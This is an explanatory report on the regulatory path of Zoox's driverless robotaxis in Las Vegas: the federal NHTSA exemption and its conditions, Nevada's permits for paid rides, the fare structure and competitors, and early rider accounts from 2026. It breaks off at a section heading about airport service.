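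Neither number is much of a guide to how many robotaxis people will see. Zoox had a fleet of 105 in July 2026. Even if all of those count towards the first year's limit, it could add another 2,395 before July 2027, or between six and seven a day. The limit would matter more if the Hayward plant reached the 10,000 vehicles a year that Zoox says it can build, because three quarters of that output would exceed it.

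The exemption lasts until 31 July 2028, but vehicles built under it may be able to stay on the road after that. Baker Donelson describes Part 555 exemptions as permission to produce non-compliant vehicles for a set period, and NHTSA said in its March notice in the Federal Register that some terms might apply throughout a vehicle's useful life. NHTSA would have little reason to set such terms if the vehicles had to stop operating when the exemption ended. To keep adding vehicles of the present design after that date, Zoox would need a renewal or a change in the standards.

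### Operational Authorizations and other conditions

The exemption determines which equipment the vehicle may lack. NHTSA uses separate documents, called Operational Authorizations, to set what the vehicle may do. The company can start commercial service under an initial authorization and request changes later. NHTSA can then expand the service in steps as the automated driving system improves, or tighten the terms if the vehicles perform badly.

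This arrangement spares Zoox a new petition each time it wants to do more, a considerable benefit given that the first took eleven months. But it gives the public less say. The public had 30 days to comment on the petition's merits and suggest terms. For later changes to the operating terms, NHTSA promised in its March notice only to publish its letters.

An Operational Authorization can restrict the roads and speeds at which the vehicles drive, as the demonstration exemption did when it kept them off roads in Clark County with limits above 45 mph. Baker Donelson and Reuters between them describe these other conditions:

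- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather.
- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all remote operators must be in the United States.
- Children under eight may not ride unaccompanied.
- Zoox must publish maps of where the vehicles operate.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- Each month, it must report events such as ADS disengagements, lane departures and citations for moving violations.
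- It must report crashes and certain other incidents within set times, and supply crash data, video and police reports.

Several of these conditions resemble those of the demonstration exemption. The rule on children appears looser, since the earlier exemption barred children under eight even with an adult. The rule on remote operators should require little change at Zoox, since its remote guidance staff already worked in the United States.

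The requirement to stop in bad weather could be more of a nuisance. Las Vegas is dry for most of the year, which makes it convenient for Zoox, but passengers who have begun to rely on the robotaxis will notice when a storm takes the whole fleet off the road at once.

NHTSA may modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. It can also order all the vehicles to stop operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk, a power Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch". Morrison told Reuters, "We have the ability to pull the exemption if we see major safety issues."

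NHTSA has said that it also wants to use the data in the reports to help write a national standard for ADS-equipped vehicles. Zoox is therefore supplying some of the evidence for rules that it and its competitors will later have to meet. This is sensible, since the agency needs data from real driving, but it means that the public will be paying to ride in the vehicles before the standard exists.

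### The vehicles Zoox had already built

Until July 2026, a Part 555 exemption could cover only vehicles built after it took effect. Zoox already had its 105 vehicles, so under that rule it would have had to build new robotaxis before it could charge passengers. It would also have needed another permission to keep the existing ones on public roads once the demonstration exemption expired.

On the day it announced the exemption, NHTSA issued an interim final rule that lets vehicles qualify even if the manufacturer built them before the exemption's effective date (Holland & Knight, 2026). An agency can put such a rule into effect without first holding the usual public comment period.

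Older vehicles do not qualify automatically, but according to NHTSA, the rule lets the administrator extend an exemption to them. The administrator evidently did so for Zoox, which charged its first fares eleven days after the announcement and could hardly have replaced its fleet in that time.

Other manufacturers can use the rule too. Previously, vehicles built before a company obtained its exemption could never enter commercial service under it, so companies had good reason to wait before building many. Now a company can build first and seek the administrator's approval later. The administrator may still refuse, so the change probably helps companies with rich owners more than those without.

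### Objections to the exemption

The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, opposed the petition on broad grounds in its comment of 10 April 2026. It represents unions in every mode of transport, including bus drivers who will share the road with Zoox's vehicles. Its members could also lose their jobs if automated vehicles succeed, which is a reason to check its arguments carefully but not to ignore them.

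The federation's main objection was to "governing by exemption". It quoted NHTSA's guidance that exemptions are "not a device to excuse non-compliance" merely because a standard is inconvenient or does not suit a manufacturer's preferred design. In that guidance, NHTSA suggests that a petition to change the rules may be the best path for a vehicle very different from anything on the road. The federation feared that an exemption for Zoox would become the de facto standard for later vehicles, and wanted NHTSA to write enforceable rules for all of them first.

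NHTSA is revising the old equipment standards and has begun work on new ones for automated driving. In the meantime, it is using exemptions to let some vehicles operate. The federation was right to expect more petitions. When NHTSA announced the Zoox decision, it was already reviewing one from Robomart, which makes a low-speed driverless delivery vehicle. But the guidance says only that a rule change "may be" the best path, and the law plainly allows an exemption for a vehicle that passes the equal-safety test.

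Zoox had wanted NHTSA to reinterpret its existing rules instead. In its June letter, Zoox (2025) supported this request by pointing out that the agency had already accepted vehicles without a driver's seat and without at least some manual controls. A new interpretation would have been quicker for Zoox, but it would not have satisfied the unions, because it need not come with the reporting duties and operating limits that NHTSA attached to the exemption.

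The federation also worried that the absence of driver controls could leave passengers trapped after a crash or a system failure. Zoox says passengers can open the doors with an emergency release and call for help through a touchscreen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The company had submitted its rescue sheet and emergency response guide to NHTSA more than two months before the federation commented.

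The lack of a driver is a more serious objection than the lack of a steering wheel, since a wheel would not help anyone open a jammed door. A bus or taxi driver can notice smoke, calm passengers and help someone who cannot move quickly. A remote assistant can do some of this by voice, if the connection works, but cannot pull anyone out of the vehicle.

Another complaint was that the petition gave too little detail about the operational design domain, so the vehicles might end up in situations they could not handle. The redactions made this hard for outsiders to judge. NHTSA responded through the exemption's conditions, which keep the vehicles out of adverse weather and require Zoox to publish maps. As a fallback, the federation wanted NHTSA to review and approve any change to the domain in advance, and the Operational Authorizations seem to provide most of that.

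The federation argued that a vehicle that depends on software and remote connections could be open to unauthorised access or malicious interference with its controls. This concern is harder to answer from what Zoox and NHTSA have made public. Zoox told Markey that the ADS checks every path that remote staff suggest. If so, an intruder who impersonated a staff member would have limited power over the vehicle.

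The problem remains, however. The Inquirer reported in 2025 that, according to Zoox, remote operators could "seize control" in unusual situations, which goes well beyond suggesting a path. Under the demonstration exemption, NHTSA also let Zoox drive empty vehicles by remote control to recover them. None of this would stop an attacker who had changed the ADS software itself. NHTSA's requirement that remote operators be in the United States may make them easier to supervise, but it does not secure the connection.

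If NHTSA granted the petition, the federation wanted data on malfunctions, remote interventions and any other significant departure from expected performance. The monthly and incident reports cover much of this. The federation also asked NHTSA to require Zoox to report on its safety workforce and to bar the company from marketing the vehicles to public transport agencies. Neither demand appears in Baker Donelson's or Reuters' account of the conditions.

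Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety had already asked in the press whether crash tests would reveal problems beyond the windscreen glass. Zoox had told NHTSA in 2022 that it completed physical tests for all the applicable standards over eighteen months, using many of the same outside test houses as the agency. NHTSA later answered Brooks's question with its finding of equal overall safety.

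These replies partly answer Brooks's concern. Independent tests are better evidence than a manufacturer's word, and NHTSA had far more information in July 2026 than the public did. But Zoox described those tests while maintaining that the vehicle met every applicable standard, including the one on glass, so its confidence then is weak evidence that the windscreen is safe. A finding about the vehicle as a whole also does not show whether better glass would make it safer.

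By July 2026, the behaviour of robotaxis in general had become a further reason for concern. That month Morrison wrote to AV developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders, and told them to "immediately focus" on fixing it. Reuters reported that robotaxis had also driven around stopped school buses, entered construction zones and frozen at busy intersections. The equal-safety test does not measure driving failures like these.

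Morrison answered that NHTSA would "not hesitate to use the full extent of our enforcement authority" if the problems continued. For Zoox, the agency can also change the operating conditions, which is quicker. But it will often learn of a problem only after a vehicle has blocked a fire engine or stopped in the wrong place, so the protection depends on how promptly Zoox reports such events and how quickly NHTSA acts.

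## Nevada's permission to charge, January 2025 to August 2026

Zoox needed Nevada's permission to charge passengers as well as federal approval to use its vehicle commercially. It had applied for the state permission by January 2025, months before it asked NHTSA for either exemption. Nevada allowed free rides during the federal dispute and appears to have approved fares in July 2026, shortly before NHTSA approved commercial use.

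### The vehicle and the business

Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates autonomous vehicles, and the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) regulates the companies that carry passengers in them. The NTA's role dates from the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017), which also revised the rules for testing and operating autonomous vehicles.

The DMV works under chapter 482A of Nevada's statutes. A company must meet the requirements for a compliance certificate before operating its vehicles on public roads. Vegas Inc's *Robotaxis green-lighted to hit Las Vegas roads* reported that in 2023 Zoox obtained the DMV's authorisation to test its robotaxi.

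The current text of the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026) defines an autonomous vehicle network company as one that connects passengers to fully autonomous vehicles "for compensation", and forbids such a company to operate without an NTA permit. Read literally, the definition might exclude a company that charges nothing, but the NTA still issued Zoox a permit for free rides.

The NTA cannot adopt regulations that conflict with chapter 482A or cover anything that chapter describes, so it has little say in how well a robotaxi must drive. It can require inspections, however, and a company must inspect every vehicle before it carries passengers and at least once a year afterwards, to ensure that the vehicle works properly and safely under chapter 482A and any applicable federal law.

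The permit is easier to get than the "certificate of public convenience and necessity" that Nevada requires of a limousine company. With that traditional kind of licence, a regulator can consider whether the public needs another operator. Under chapter 706B, the NTA has to issue a permit to any robotaxi company that meets the requirements. It must do so within 30 days of having a complete application and deciding that the company qualifies. The steps before that can take a long time, as they did for Zoox.

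The application fee depends on how many vehicles the company wants to use in its first 12 months, up to $500,000 for more than 7,000 vehicles (Nevada Administrative Code, 2018). A company therefore has some reason to ask for only as many vehicles as it expects to need. In later years it also pays an assessment based on its gross revenue in Nevada, separate from the state tax on fares.

### What a company owes its passengers

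Nevada lets a company with a permit charge fares and largely set the amounts itself. The NTA may set a maximum fare only for emergencies. The company must publish its rates and how it calculates fares on its website or in its app, and offer each passenger an estimate before they get in. It may accept only electronic payment.

Zoox said customers would see the whole fare before booking and would not pay extra if the robotaxi took a longer route than planned, according to DeMattia in *Zoox's Autonomous Pod Without A Steering Wheel Wants Your Money Now*.

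Chapter 706B also forbids companies from taking passengers on a longer route than necessary, which it defines as any route other than the one with the lowest fare. It exempts anything the vehicle does in keeping with its operational design domain or technological capabilities. The exemption is sensible for a vehicle that cannot use every road, but it is broad. It would probably have covered the trip through the Luxor car park that a Las Vegas columnist took during the free service, even if Zoox had been charging by the mile.

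Before each ride, the company must give the passenger the vehicle's licence plate number. Afterwards it must send a receipt with the start and end points, the time, the distance and an itemised fare. It must also have a system for handling complaints during business hours and tell passengers how to contact the NTA.

A robotaxi company may not legally charge a passenger more because of a physical disability. It must ask whether the passenger needs a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, but it does not have to own one. If it has none to offer, it must direct the passenger to an accessible alternative where one exists.

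Chapter 706B requires at least $1.5 million in insurance for injuries and property damage in any one crash while the vehicle is providing a ride. Las Vegas Weekly reported that Nevada law requires $5 million per vehicle, but that figure probably comes from the DMV's separate rules on testing.

Under the law, a ride begins when the company accepts a request and ends when the last passenger gets out. This definition affects both insurance and crash reports. The company has to report crashes to the NTA for its first six months and again for its first full year, but only those that happened during a ride. The requirement doesn't cover crashes that happen while a robotaxi is driving empty and has no request to answer.

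In these reports, the company gives only the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries and damage. The NTA uses the reports mainly to judge whether the insurance minimum is high enough. It must keep each company's figures confidential and give the legislature only combined totals. Zoox's reports to NHTSA contain more information about how safely it drives.

The NTA's power to impose penalties is also limited. It can suspend or revoke a permit, or fine the company up to $100,000 per violation, only if the violation is wilful and endangers public safety in a way unrelated to chapter 482A. Bad driving by the software would be hard to punish on those terms, because it is unlikely to be wilful and regulating it is mainly the DMV's responsibility. Zoox's permit is stricter and makes any failure to follow the NTA's rules grounds for suspension or revocation.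 If the permit and the statute conflicted, Zoox could argue that the statute should prevail.

### Cities and counties

Nevada's cities and counties may not tax a licensed company's robotaxi service, require a local permit for it, or impose rules on it that do not apply to everyone who operates a motor vehicle there. They can require the same business licence, at the same fee, as they do for other businesses.

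Airports are an important exception, because the law lets them require a permit, charge a fee and set other conditions.

Clark County, which includes the Strip, is unhappy with the arrangement. A county spokesperson told Fortune that the county does not authorise robotaxis but is "directly impacted" by them, and named the fire department, the business licence office and the airport among the affected departments. The county was still working out how to handle robotaxis, according to *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026).

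The complaint is strongest when it concerns the fire department. The county can charge for a business licence and set terms at the airport, but it cannot impose a special fee on robotaxi companies if their vehicles keep getting in the way of fire engines. But separate rules from each local government would be awkward for a service whose trips may cross several boundaries. Most of the Strip, for instance, is outside the city of Las Vegas.

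### Zoox's application

Zoox probably applied to the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) in December 2024, because its docket number is 24-12019 and the NTA's docket numbers begin with the year and month. The NTA's *Notice of Application* (2025), dated 17 January, describes a request to use up to 100 vehicles within a specified part of Clark County during the first 12 months of the permit. Competitors and others with a direct and substantial interest had until 18 February to ask to take part in the case. Zoox asked the NTA to keep some of its information confidential, as Tesla and Waymo later did.

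In January 2025, Zoox still maintained that its vehicle met every applicable federal standard. If NHTSA had agreed, Zoox would have needed no exemption and could have begun charging as soon as Nevada allowed it. The plan for paid rides by the end of 2025 was therefore more realistic then than it looked by the autumn.

The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Order and Permit* (2025), dated 18 June, gave Zoox interim authority to carry passengers in Clark County "as free rides only", using no more than 65 vehicles. The permission was to last until the agency decided Zoox's application or ordered otherwise.

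Zoox's June permit from the NTA, numbered AVNC 001, Sub 1, cancelled an earlier one numbered AVNC 001 and followed what the NTA called a "Revised Interim Approval". Zoox had already given free rides from Resorts World in 2025 to members of an early rider programme, so the June permit may have revised the terms of an existing service.

The date is a little surprising because thirteen days earlier Zoox had asked NHTSA for an exemption to settle the investigation of its vehicles, and NHTSA did not grant one until August. Nevada therefore authorised passenger service while the vehicle's compliance with federal law was still in dispute. The NTA had no power to settle that dispute, but it required inspections that took account of federal law, and it could have waited seven weeks for NHTSA's decision.

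In August 2025 the federal demonstration exemption set a tighter limit, at first 50 vehicles across all Zoox's cities.

### The permit to charge fares

By then the NTA had held a hearing on Zoox's application. In August 2025 its spokeswoman, Teri Williams, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that it would issue the permit for paid rides once Zoox submitted "several compliance items" that the commissioners had required at the hearing. Zoox could then operate up to 100 vehicles, according to the newspaper's *Zoox’s Las Vegas robotaxi service moved closer to reality with federal exemption*.

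Williams did not list the items, but they may have been similar to those in the NTA's later draft order for Waymo. Waymo had to supply a sworn statement and an inspection report for each vehicle, file its rates, pay any outstanding fees and tell the NTA when its app was finished so that officials could check it. A company of Zoox's size should be able to do all this in much less than a year.

Zoox may have had little reason to hurry to get a Nevada permit to charge, because the demonstration exemption forbade fares and the permit would have been useless until NHTSA granted the commercial exemption. A Zoox spokeswoman nevertheless told the newspaper that the demonstration exemption would not affect the company's plans for paid rides. Her statement seems to conflict with the ban on fares, unless Zoox was already counting on the commercial exemption, for which it applied later that month.

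A search of the NTA's documents did not find the order that allowed fares, so its exact date, area and conditions remain uncertain. In the best account, written on 19 August 2026, Gioino reports that the NTA amended Zoox's existing permit in July to allow paid rides and up to 100 vehicles, two weeks before Tesla received interim approval. If Tesla's approval also came in July, as the account suggests, Zoox must have received its amended permit by about the middle of the month.

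The number supports this account, since Zoox requested 100 vehicles in its application and Williams had said it would get that many. The area was probably the part of Clark County within Zoox's approved operational design domain, as it was under the interim permit. The conditions probably resembled those in Waymo's draft order.

The minutes of the NTA's general session on 9 July contain no Zoox item, but Zoox's permit may not have needed another vote. The commissioners had already considered the application in 2025, and Williams's statement suggests that only paperwork remained. In Waymo's case, the draft order let the deputy commissioner issue the permit without another vote once the company had met the conditions.

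Zoox said on 30 July that it was still working with regulators in both Nevada and California, Smart Cities Dive reported. If Nevada had amended the permit two weeks before, Zoox may still have had to file its rates or finish some other task before the first paid ride. It may also have been describing two states at different stages in one sentence.

When Zoox announced the starting date on 5 August, DeMattia reported that the company had state permission to charge in Nevada but nowhere else. The NTA could not have granted that permission at its next general session, on 20 August, because the session came ten days after the first fares and Zoox's application was not on the agenda. This is good evidence that Zoox had its permit before it charged anyone, although only one news report gives the July date.

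Zoox's state permit limits it to 100 vehicles, far below the federal limit of 2,500 a year. The state limit did not restrict Zoox at first, because the company was running only about 50 vehicles on the Strip in August, according to Gioino. Zoox would need the NTA's agreement to go beyond 100.

### Tesla, Waymo and Aviari

On 20 August 2026, ten days after Zoox's first paid rides, the NTA's commissioners unanimously approved paid robotaxi services from three more companies. Tesla may use up to 5,000 vehicles in its first 12 months, and Waymo and Aviari Services up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

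Aviari, much less well known than the other two, is a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber Technologies, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). Uber had agreed in March to offer Zoox's vehicles through its app, so it is both a partner of Zoox and the owner of a possible competitor. Nevada law lets robotaxi companies work with other licensed transport companies, including app-based ones such as Uber. With its own permit, Aviari could also offer robotaxis without relying on a partner's.

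Tesla's limit is 50 times Zoox's because each company received the number it had requested. The difference does not mean that the NTA considers Tesla's vehicles safer. Tesla's request for 5,000 vehicles was already in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) in June, and Zoox had requested only 100 in an application that was by then a year and a half old. The limits are also a poor guide to how many vehicles each company has ready. Zoox had only 105 vehicles in total in July, including those outside Nevada.

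In July the NTA had given Tesla interim approval to start with only ten vehicles, on an approved corridor along the Strip and at no more than 45 mph. They could not pick up passengers within a quarter of a mile of the airport without further permission. Tesla had to mark each vehicle "Robotaxi", tell riders before each trip that the vehicle was driverless, and provide "appropriate human supervision" under SAE International standards.

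An NTA spokesperson told Fortune that ten was an interim figure and that a hearing would decide on the full 5,000. Gioino suggested that Tesla started lower than Zoox because Zoox had a longer record in Nevada, which is plausible, since Zoox had been testing in Las Vegas since 2019. Gioino also suggested that the NTA was using Zoox's gradual expansion as a template. That looks doubtful after the hearing, because the NTA raised Tesla's authorised maximum from ten to 5,000 within weeks, whereas Zoox took about 13 months to go from 65 vehicles to 100.

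Gioino also saw the supervision requirement as a sign that Nevada was unwilling to give Tesla the freedom it had in Austin, where some of its robotaxis had run without a safety monitor in the vehicle since January. Nevada may have been unwilling in July, but the August approval was for fully autonomous vehicles.

After the approvals, each of the three companies still needed a permit before it could carry passengers, and the NTA would issue one only after its staff had checked that the company met the conditions. InsideEVs was therefore premature in writing that the companies "can now operate". The companies had to submit inspection documents and rates, maintain insurance, and give local first responders an emergency contact available 24 hours a day. The emergency contact partly addresses Clark County's concern about its fire department, but does not ensure that a stopped vehicle will be moved.

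A company also needs the NTA's agreement before changing its approved operational design domain, service boundary or operating terms. The NTA therefore controls where robotaxis go, though it cannot set standards for how they drive. The approved area includes Harry Reid International Airport, but each company still needs the county aviation department's authorisation to serve the airport.

On 16 July a group of taxi companies that included Nevada Yellow Cab petitioned to intervene in Waymo's case, saying its members managed or operated more than 1,000 taxis, nearly half of those on Las Vegas roads. It argued that Waymo's plans, together with the other applications, would fundamentally change the industry and affect its members' business and employees. The NTA's chairman, Vaughn Hartung, denied the petition 12 days later.

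The taxi companies were surely right that 7,000 robotaxis would affect them, if that many ever arrived, since by their own figures the city had somewhat more than 2,000 taxis. However, a robotaxi company does not have to show that the public needs its service, so harm to competitors would have been a weak reason to refuse a permit. The draft order for Waymo makes the related point that robotaxi permits are issued under a separate system from traditional carriers' certificates. But the petition asked only for a chance to take part, and the NTA could have heard the taxi companies without giving them what they wanted.

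The Livery Operator's Association, a limousine trade group, objected to the secrecy of Tesla's application. Tesla had asked the NTA to permanently withhold information about its vehicles' automated-driving capabilities, staff training, prices and initial plans for Nevada. On 5 August the association demanded an unredacted copy. Commissioner Louis Csoka, who had reviewed the full application in private the day before, found that every redaction was proper. The association appealed to the full NTA on 10 August.

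The association's members have a commercial interest in seeing a rival's plans, but it is odd to keep prices secret permanently when the law requires a company to publish its rates once it charges fares. Confidentiality before launch is easier to defend, though it leaves the public with little to examine while the NTA is making its decision. The same was true of the parts of its application that Zoox had asked to keep confidential.

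Under its draft order, Waymo had 120 days to meet the conditions, after which the deputy commissioner could cancel the approval. If the NTA issued the order on the day of the meeting, the deadline would be 18 December 2026. Zoox obtained its paid permit about 11 months after the NTA said that only compliance items remained, so either Zoox had no such deadline or the NTA gave it more time.

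## The first fares, 10 August 2026

Zoox started charging for rides on Monday, 10 August, five days after announcing the date. It had already explained publicly how it would calculate fares, but not how much a typical ride would cost.

### How Zoox calculates a fare

A Zoox spokesperson told DeMattia that each fare would consist of a base amount plus charges for distance and time, and that some trips would also carry a destination fee. If Zoox uses fixed rates per mile and per minute, the calculation is:

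fare = base fare + (miles × rate per mile) + (minutes × rate per minute) + any destination fee

The passenger chooses a pickup point and a destination in the app. Zoox works out the best route and sets the price based on that route's distance and expected travel time. The app shows the full price before the passenger books, and the price does not rise if the vehicle takes a longer route.

Zoox therefore pays for any detour. KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, contrasted this with ride-hailing services that can adjust a fare based on the driver's route. Zoox presumably also pays for traffic delays, because it has to estimate the travel time before the trip begins, but its promise covers only the route.

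The promise is less generous if the best route for a Zoox is longer than a human driver's. The 45 mph limit in the demonstration exemption kept the robotaxis off the freeways in practice. If a similar limit applies to the paid service, the original price may include some extra distance. This would make little difference on a trip between two hotels on the Strip, but could matter more on a trip from the airport.

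Waymo's prices work in much the same way. According to its *Trip pricing*, Waymo charges for distance and time on the most direct route, with a minimum price for every trip, and does not change the fare if the car re-routes unexpectedly. But the price can also depend on the time of day, demand and how many cars are available nearby.

Zoox did not mention demand when it announced its fares. Whether fares rise with demand could be important in Las Vegas, where thousands of people may leave a concert at once. Raising prices at such times leads some of them to travel another way. If Zoox keeps the same price and number of vehicles, passengers have to wait longer instead. The spokesperson introduced the formula with "To begin", so the company may change it.

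Before the launch, Zoox declined to give further details of its fares, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Press coverage since then does not seem to have included the base amount, the rates per mile and per minute, or the size of the destination fees, but Nevada law requires Zoox to publish its rates.

A passenger's itemised receipt might supply some of the missing fare details. They can't be worked out from the total price of one ride, because many combinations of base fare, rates and fees would produce the same total.

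### Destination fees and taxes

KTNV reported that extra fees might apply at Harry Reid International Airport, the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena. On the first day, the fees could apply only at the two venues, because airport trips did not start until September. Zoox said passengers going to the venues would have designated pickup and drop-off areas, but did not say whether it would keep the fees or pass them on to the venues.

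An airport fee is not peculiar to Zoox. Waymo also lists an airport access fee among its possible surcharges.

Nevada also charges robotaxi companies an excise tax of 3% of the total fare, under the Nevada Legislature's *CHAPTER 372B* (2026). The total includes all fees and surcharges, so the tax applies to a destination fee too.

Zoox pays this tax to the state but probably passes the cost on to passengers, since KTNV said they might have to pay "applicable taxes" on top of the fare. Nevada charges the same 3% on fares for taxis and app-based companies such as Uber and Lyft, so the tax gives Zoox no advantage or disadvantage against its main rivals.

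### Comfort-tier prices

Zoox said it aimed to compete with the comfort tier of ride-hailing, which offers newer and roomier cars. When the free service opened in September 2025, Levinson had told the Las Vegas Review-Journal only that prices would be "competitive with other ride hailing options."

According to Reuters, comfort-tier fares are typically 20% to 40% higher than standard ones. Suppose that a standard trip costs $15, a figure chosen only for illustration. The same trip in the comfort tier would cost between $18 and $21:

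- $15 × 1.20 = $18
- $15 × 1.40 = $21

A Zoox has no driver to tip, so tips can remove some or all of the difference. A rider who adds 20% to a standard $15 fare also pays $18, while one who never tips would pay $3 to $6 more for the Zoox.

The comfort tier is also a rather loose guide to price. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) compared quotes for one trip from the writer's home to Comerica Park in Detroit. Uber quoted $52 for a standard car and $81 for a Comfort car, which is 56% more. Lyft quoted $87 and $96, a difference of 10%. Both differences fall outside Reuters' range, and Lyft's standard car cost more than Uber's Comfort car.

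These quotes are for a single trip in another city, so they can't be used to predict a fare on the Strip. They do show that Zoox could match one company's comfort price and still charge much more or less than the other.

A driverless ride might cost more than one with a driver, which Carscoops found counterintuitive because lower labour costs were supposed to be a major attraction of robotaxis. Zoox still has to pay for the vehicles, depots and remote staff, and its fleet is small. Axios wrote that the return on Amazon's investment depends on how fast Zoox can spread the cost over a much larger fleet.

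Zoox had only about 50 vehicles on the Strip, so undercutting Uber and Lyft might also have attracted more people than it could carry. A higher price brings in more money from the same number of trips and discourages some people from queuing.

### What riders have paid

A search of news reports and riders' accounts found only one paid ride with a stated price. *Zoox Robotaxis in Las Vegas*, on the travel site Las Vegas Then and Now, reports that its author paid $28 to go from the airport to the Bellagio, a casino hotel near the middle of the Strip. The ride is undated, but it must have taken place on or after 3 September, when Zoox began serving the airport.

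The author wrote that an Uber or Lyft for this trip usually costs about $20 before a tip, and that a taxi costs about the same as the Zoox. These are general figures, not quotes from the same time as the Zoox fare, when an Uber or Lyft could have cost more or less.

On these figures the Zoox cost 40% more than a ride-hailing trip, at the top of the range Reuters gave for the comfort tier. A 20% tip would raise the $20 ride-hailing fare to $24, still $4 less than the Zoox. The author considered Zoox's prices "essentially at parity" with Uber's and Lyft's once tips are included, but that understates the difference in this case.

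The $28 fare may include an airport fee, so it is a poor guide to the price of a short trip between two hotels. It also doesn't show whether Zoox charges more on busy evenings.

A second account, *Zoox Ride in Las Vegas from Aria to Wynn on 09/05/2026* (Herger, 2026), describes a trip between the two casino resorts on 5 September, after paid rides had begun, but its text gives no price. The ride took 13 minutes, after a 26-minute wait.

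The table sets the one observed Zoox fare beside the other comparisons. Only the last row contains a price that someone paid to Zoox.

| Trip | Standard ride-hailing fare | Comfort or Zoox fare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative trip, using Reuters' range | $15 | $18 to $21 | 20% to 40% |
| Uber in Detroit, quoted by Carscoops | $52 | $81 | 56% |
| Lyft in Detroit, quoted by Carscoops | $87 | $96 | 10% |
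| Zoox from the airport to the Bellagio, from Las Vegas Then and Now | About $20 before a tip | $28 | About 40% |

### The service on the first day

Fox Business confirmed in September that paid rides had begun on 10 August as planned. Most of the detailed coverage appeared the week before the launch, so it describes Zoox's plans rather than what happened that day.

Passengers still had to travel between fixed stops. Las Vegas Then and Now lists 15 besides the airport:

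- **On or near the northern Strip:** Fontainebleau, Resorts World, Wynn, the Fashion Show shopping mall, the Las Vegas Convention Center and the Sphere
- **On or near the central and southern Strip:** Bellagio, Aria, New York-New York, MGM Grand, Topgolf, Excalibur, Luxor and Mandalay Bay
- **West of the Strip:** AREA15

This list dates from September or later, so Zoox may have added one or two of the stops after the first paid rides. It also leaves out T-Mobile Arena, which Fox Business listed as a destination in the app. Zoox therefore probably served around 15 places on 10 August, including all five from the first free service.

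Even with fixed stops, the service was much more useful than in 2025. The increase from five stops to 15 raised the number of possible pairings from ten to 105, if Zoox accepts a booking between any two. Some of those pairs are close enough to walk between, and none helps a resident going home to the suburbs.

The launch coverage did not give the hours of service. Zoox's operational design domain for Las Vegas had included day and night driving since 2025, but the company may not have accepted bookings around the clock.

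The fleet had not grown as quickly as the number of stops, which had roughly tripled since the free service opened. Levinson had spoken of "a few dozen" vehicles at the opening, and in August 2026 Zoox was running about 50 on the Strip, too few to carry many people in an hour.

If each ride takes 13 minutes, like Herger's, and the vehicle needs another 17 minutes to reach and pick up the next passenger, it can complete two rides an hour, and the whole fleet can complete 100. This rough illustration assumes that no vehicle is charging, being cleaned or out of service. Still, it suggests how easily a crowd leaving one large event could produce a long wait.

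The main change for passengers was that they now paid for the ride, accepting a price in the app before booking. The vehicle and the way of boarding stayed the same. Passengers could already choose the colour of the vehicle's lights to help them recognise it, and pair a phone to play their own music.

Zoox's vehicles also handle some of the jobs that a driver does between trips. According to Axios, interior cameras check whether the vehicle is clean before it goes to the next passenger, and the system warns people who leave a phone or a cup of coffee behind. These checks matter more than when the rides were free, because paying passengers have more reason to be annoyed by a dirty seat.

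Zoox's competitor Motional offered public robotaxi rides in Las Vegas before Zoox did. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, announced on 13 March 2026 that Uber customers there could be matched with the company's robotaxis. *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026) puts the company's total at more than 130,000 public rides by then. It also describes the Uber service as being in a supervised phase, so Motional's vehicles were not yet a fully driverless alternative to Zoox's.

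Waymo and Tesla were closer rivals in that respect, but Nevada had not yet approved their full applications for paid service. Human drivers were the more important competition on 10 August. A taxi or an Uber could take a passenger to an address not on Zoox's list, and guests at a hotel with taxis waiting outside could get one immediately.

### Demand after the free rides

TNW's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* quoted Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, as saying that paid operations would bring "a new hard", however hard the technology had been to build. "It's different when it's free vs. when the customer is going to pay," she said.

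This is a sensible view. A passenger paying $28 can compare the whole trip with a taxi, and may be less willing than someone taking a free ride for fun to accept a long wait or a stop at the far end of a casino. A smooth ride in an unusual vehicle may not make up for a late arrival.

On 30 July, before the fares began, Funk and O'Neil reported that at least a couple of people were waiting at most stops along the Strip. The projected waiting time kept changing, which made it hard for passengers to plan.

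Riders still faced waits after Zoox began charging. Herger wrote on 5 September that demand remained high and that the app often showed no vehicles available. Herger felt lucky to get one this time, though it took 26 minutes to arrive. The passenger at the airport waited 35 minutes. Both waits were much longer than the 15-minute average the Las Vegas columnist had recorded over four free rides in 2025.

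These few rides cannot show that waiting times rose after 10 August. The 2025 figure comes from a service with fewer stops, and passengers at the airport, a new destination, may have had to wait for a vehicle to come from the Strip. Herger's trip was also on the Saturday of Labor Day weekend, when Las Vegas is usually crowded.

Long waits show that more people wanted rides than the available vehicles could promptly carry, but a fleet of about 50 could be short of vehicles even if many former passengers had stopped using it. Measuring the effect of the fares would require the number of booking requests before and after they began, including requests that Zoox could not meet.

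There is slightly better evidence that some people who had tried the service for free were willing to pay. Las Vegas Then and Now had taken several rides before the one from the airport and would do it again "in a heartbeat", although a taxi would have cost about the same and might well have come sooner. Herger was on a fifth Zoox ride, though a Zoox employee had been on board for the first four.

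Both passengers write about their trips, and Herger's site is devoted to self-driving cars, so they are probably more patient with a new robotaxi than most visitors. Carscoops predicted that the novelty would eventually wear off and that the premium price could then limit Zoox's appeal. Accounts from two enthusiasts in the first months of paid service are not enough to test that prediction.

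## A wider service area and the Uber app, September to December 2026

Between September and November 2026, Zoox extended its service to the airport and Downtown Las Vegas and added a second way to book rides. It did not say how many more vehicles, if any, it had put into service for the expansion. By early December, Waymo and Motional were also selling fully driverless rides in the city.

### The airport, 3 September

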